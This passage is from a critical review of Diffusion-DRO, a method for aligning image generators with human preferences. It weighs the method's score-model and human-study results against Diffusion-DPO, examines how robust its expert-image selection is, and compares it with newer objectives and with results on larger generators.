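CLIP is the only scoring model that does not favour Diffusion-DRO. By CLIP score, Diffusion-DRO beat the released Diffusion-DPO on only 41.4% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts and 39.1% of the HPDv2 prompts. It also lost narrowly to the untuned model on HPDv2, winning on 46.6% of prompts, with a margin of error under 2 points. Wu and colleagues attribute such losses to drift away from the text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 shares with CLIP, but the released Diffusion-DPO uses the same encoder and raised the CLIP score from 0.337 to 0.343. Users who care most about images matching their prompts therefore have some reason to prefer the released Diffusion-DPO.

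The results also depend on the training images. With expert images selected using PickScore, Diffusion-DRO's CLIP win rate against the released Diffusion-DPO was 51.8% on Pick-a-Pic and 44.8% on HPDv2.

### What people preferred

For the user study, Wu and colleagues drew 60 prompts from HPDv2 for each comparison, 15 from each category. They collected 35 responses per prompt through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Whichever image most respondents preferred won the prompt. The intervals below treat the prompts as a random sample:

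| Baseline | Prompts won by Diffusion-DRO | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63–84% |
| Diffusion-KTO, from the fine-tuned model | 40 of 60 | 66.67% | 54–77% |
| Diffusion-DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 34 of 60 | 56.67% | 44–68% |

The last row does not establish a difference. Wu and colleagues take it as support for the score models, whose average win rate for the same comparison was 59.6%, but it is equally compatible with a tie or a slight preference for Diffusion-DPO.

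People preferred Diffusion-DRO to Diffusion-KTO. The Diffusion-KTO model had barely changed from the fine-tuned model, so this was in effect a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 500 images. It is the best evidence from human judgements that Diffusion-DRO's training procedure adds something beyond the images.

The majority rule hides how strong the preferences were. If each respondent had a 55% chance of choosing Diffusion-DRO's image, a majority of the 35 respondents would choose it on about 72% of prompts. The 75% win rate against the untuned model could therefore reflect a mild preference or a strong one, and the paper does not give the vote totals needed to tell which.

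### New prompts, but no label errors or rater groups

Wu and colleagues use HPDv2 to test the models outside the training domain. The win rates hardly changed. By PickScore, Diffusion-DRO beat Diffusion-DPO started from the fine-tuned model on 63.6% of HPDv2 prompts and 64.0% of Pick-a-Pic prompts, so the gain evidently extends beyond prompts from one web application.

These results are weaker evidence about performance under a real distribution shift. HPSv2 was trained on the human choices in HPDv2 and then used to select the expert images, so the tastes behind that collection had already shaped the training data. The advantage also did not clearly grow on the new prompts, although one would expect it to with a robust method. The lead over the same Diffusion-DPO model fell from 0.21 to 0.16 on PickScore and rose from 0.06 to 0.09 on ImageReward. The paper gives no separate win rates for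 the four categories, so the average could hide a weak one.

The comparison did not include a test with label errors. Flipping winners and losers in Pick-a-Pic would be unfair, because it would harm only Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DRO ignores those labels, but it is affected by errors in the scores used to pick its expert images. Suppose true quality is normally distributed and the score adds random noise with the same spread. The 500 highest-scoring images out of a million would then average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, instead of 3.5 without noise, so they would still be very good. A consistent bias is more dangerous, because anime could fill much of the top 500 if the score slightly favoured it.

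*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* reports a test of this kind for LAIR, a 2026 method that trains on PickScore ratings of whole groups of images. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the ratings lowered ImageReward from 0.81 to 0.76, and a standard deviation of 1.0 lowered it to 0.70. The untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.17. The test did not cover consistent bias either.

The tests of Diffusion-DRO also don't account for differences between people. A single score model picked all 500 images, and no result is broken down by rater. Wu and colleagues suggest that one could collect expert images for an individual's preferences in the same way, but they did not try it.

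### Rival objectives

Several papers from 2026 propose other replacements for the Diffusion-DPO loss. Linear-DPO starts from its gradient, which is an ordinary fine-tuning gradient on the winner minus one on the loser, multiplied by a weight that falls as the margin $m$ grows. Li and colleagues argue that this weight fades too early for image generation, where fine detail needs many small updates. They use

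$$0.5-0.2\,m,\quad\text{kept between } 0.01 \text{ and } 1,$$

in place of $\sigma(-m)$, and they replace the frozen reference model with a moving average of the model in training. The new weight is in fact lower than the old one for margins between about 1.8 and 4.6. Much of the continued learning probably comes from the moving reference, which keeps pulling the margins back towards zero.

LAIR groups all the images that share a prompt. It lowers the model's denoising error on the better ones and raises it on the rest, with a quadratic penalty against large changes. When *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* replaced the ratings with only the identity of the best image in each group, LAIR kept 95% of its ImageReward gain. This fits the results for Diffusion-DRO, where having good images to imitate also mattered most. However, LAIR still pushed the model away from the other images.

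Diffusion-LPO uses rankings instead of ratings. In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) combine users' choices for a prompt into a ranked list and train the model to prefer each image to every image ranked below it. They report that this consistently beat pairwise DPO methods in image generation, editing and personalised tuning.

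None of these papers includes Diffusion-DRO, but an indirect comparison is possible, because two of them tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Diffusion-DPO on HPDv2 prompts as Wu and colleagues did. The table shows the gain over the untuned model within each paper. The gains for Diffusion-DPO agree closely, which suggests that the set-ups are similar enough for a rough ranking:

| Method | Gain in PickScore | Gain in ImageReward |
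|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, in three papers | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 500 expert images | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic v2 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion-DRO, experts chosen by HPSv2 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DRO, experts chosen by PickScore | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| Linear-DPO | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| LAIR | 1.28 | 0.74 |

Diffusion-DRO performs much better than Diffusion-DPO and about as well as the newer objectives, or slightly worse. LAIR and the second version of Diffusion-DRO both use PickScore as their training signal, which inflates their PickScore results.

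The rivals do not give badly ranked pairs the extra weight of worst-case training. In Linear-DPO, a pair with a margin of −4 has twice the effect of a pair with a margin of 0, about the same as in plain preference optimisation. DMPO goes the other way. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, replace the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence behind Diffusion-DPO with the reverse one, so that the model concentrates on the main preference. The slope of their loss is

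$$\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,(m-m^*),\qquad m^*=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. The target margin $m^*$ has the same formula as the one for worst-case labels. But at $\alpha=0.1$, a pair with a margin of −4 has only a fifth of the effect of a pair with a margin of 0, so DMPO discounts surprising labels much as Dr. DPO does.

A worst-case version of a listwise method exists in theory. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the adversary change the recorded ranking of a list of responses, the usual setting for language models. The worst ranking is the reverse of the model's own order. For a list of two, the added penalty depends on the positive part of the margin, as in TPO's label term. The same formula could be added to Diffusion-LPO, but there appears to be no published test of it on an image generator.

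### Larger and newer generators

Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 have predicted results on Stable Diffusion XL poorly. On HPDv2 prompts, Linear-DPO led Diffusion-DPO by 0.69 in PickScore on the smaller model and by 0.07 on the larger one. LAIR's lead shrank from 0.84 to 0.08. Diffusion-DRO's lead of 0.52 over the released Diffusion-DPO was measured only on the smaller model.

One reason to doubt Diffusion-DRO is that it closely resembles supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning made Stable Diffusion XL worse in Fu and colleagues' tests, and again in Li and colleagues' later tests of Linear-DPO, where it worsened every reported score on every prompt set.

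Better examples might solve this. In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion XL by weighted imitation of 100 of its own images, which they chose from at least 40,000 using three score models. They report higher scores than Diffusion-DPO and other preference methods, including on two score models they had not used for selection. They left PickScore out of the evaluation to avoid bias, but kept HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score, although they had used both to choose the images. CRAFT scored only slightly higher than Diffusion-DPO (58.0% against 57.2%) on GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the right objects, colours and counts.

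Human judgements on the larger model are rare. In a blind study by Xu and colleagues, raters preferred ToPO, which weights timesteps and image regions, to Diffusion-DPO in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. Both methods had the same training budget, which removes a weakness of comparisons with released models. However, ToPO trained for only 500 updates, and such a short run favours the method that learns faster, which may not be the one that performs better after longer training.

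*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports another comparison on both models. It used the same five score models to rank the training images and to judge the results, so high scores there are weak evidence of better images.

The evidence is even thinner for flow-matching generators, which predict a velocity instead of noise. Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with Linear-DPO on newer, higher-quality preference pairs from HPDv3. They report favourable win rates against the untuned model, supervised fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO on three prompt sets, but they measured these only with HPSv3, a score model from the same project as the training data. Diffusion-DRO's loss should work for flow-matching models with small changes, but no published result shows whether it would keep its advantage.
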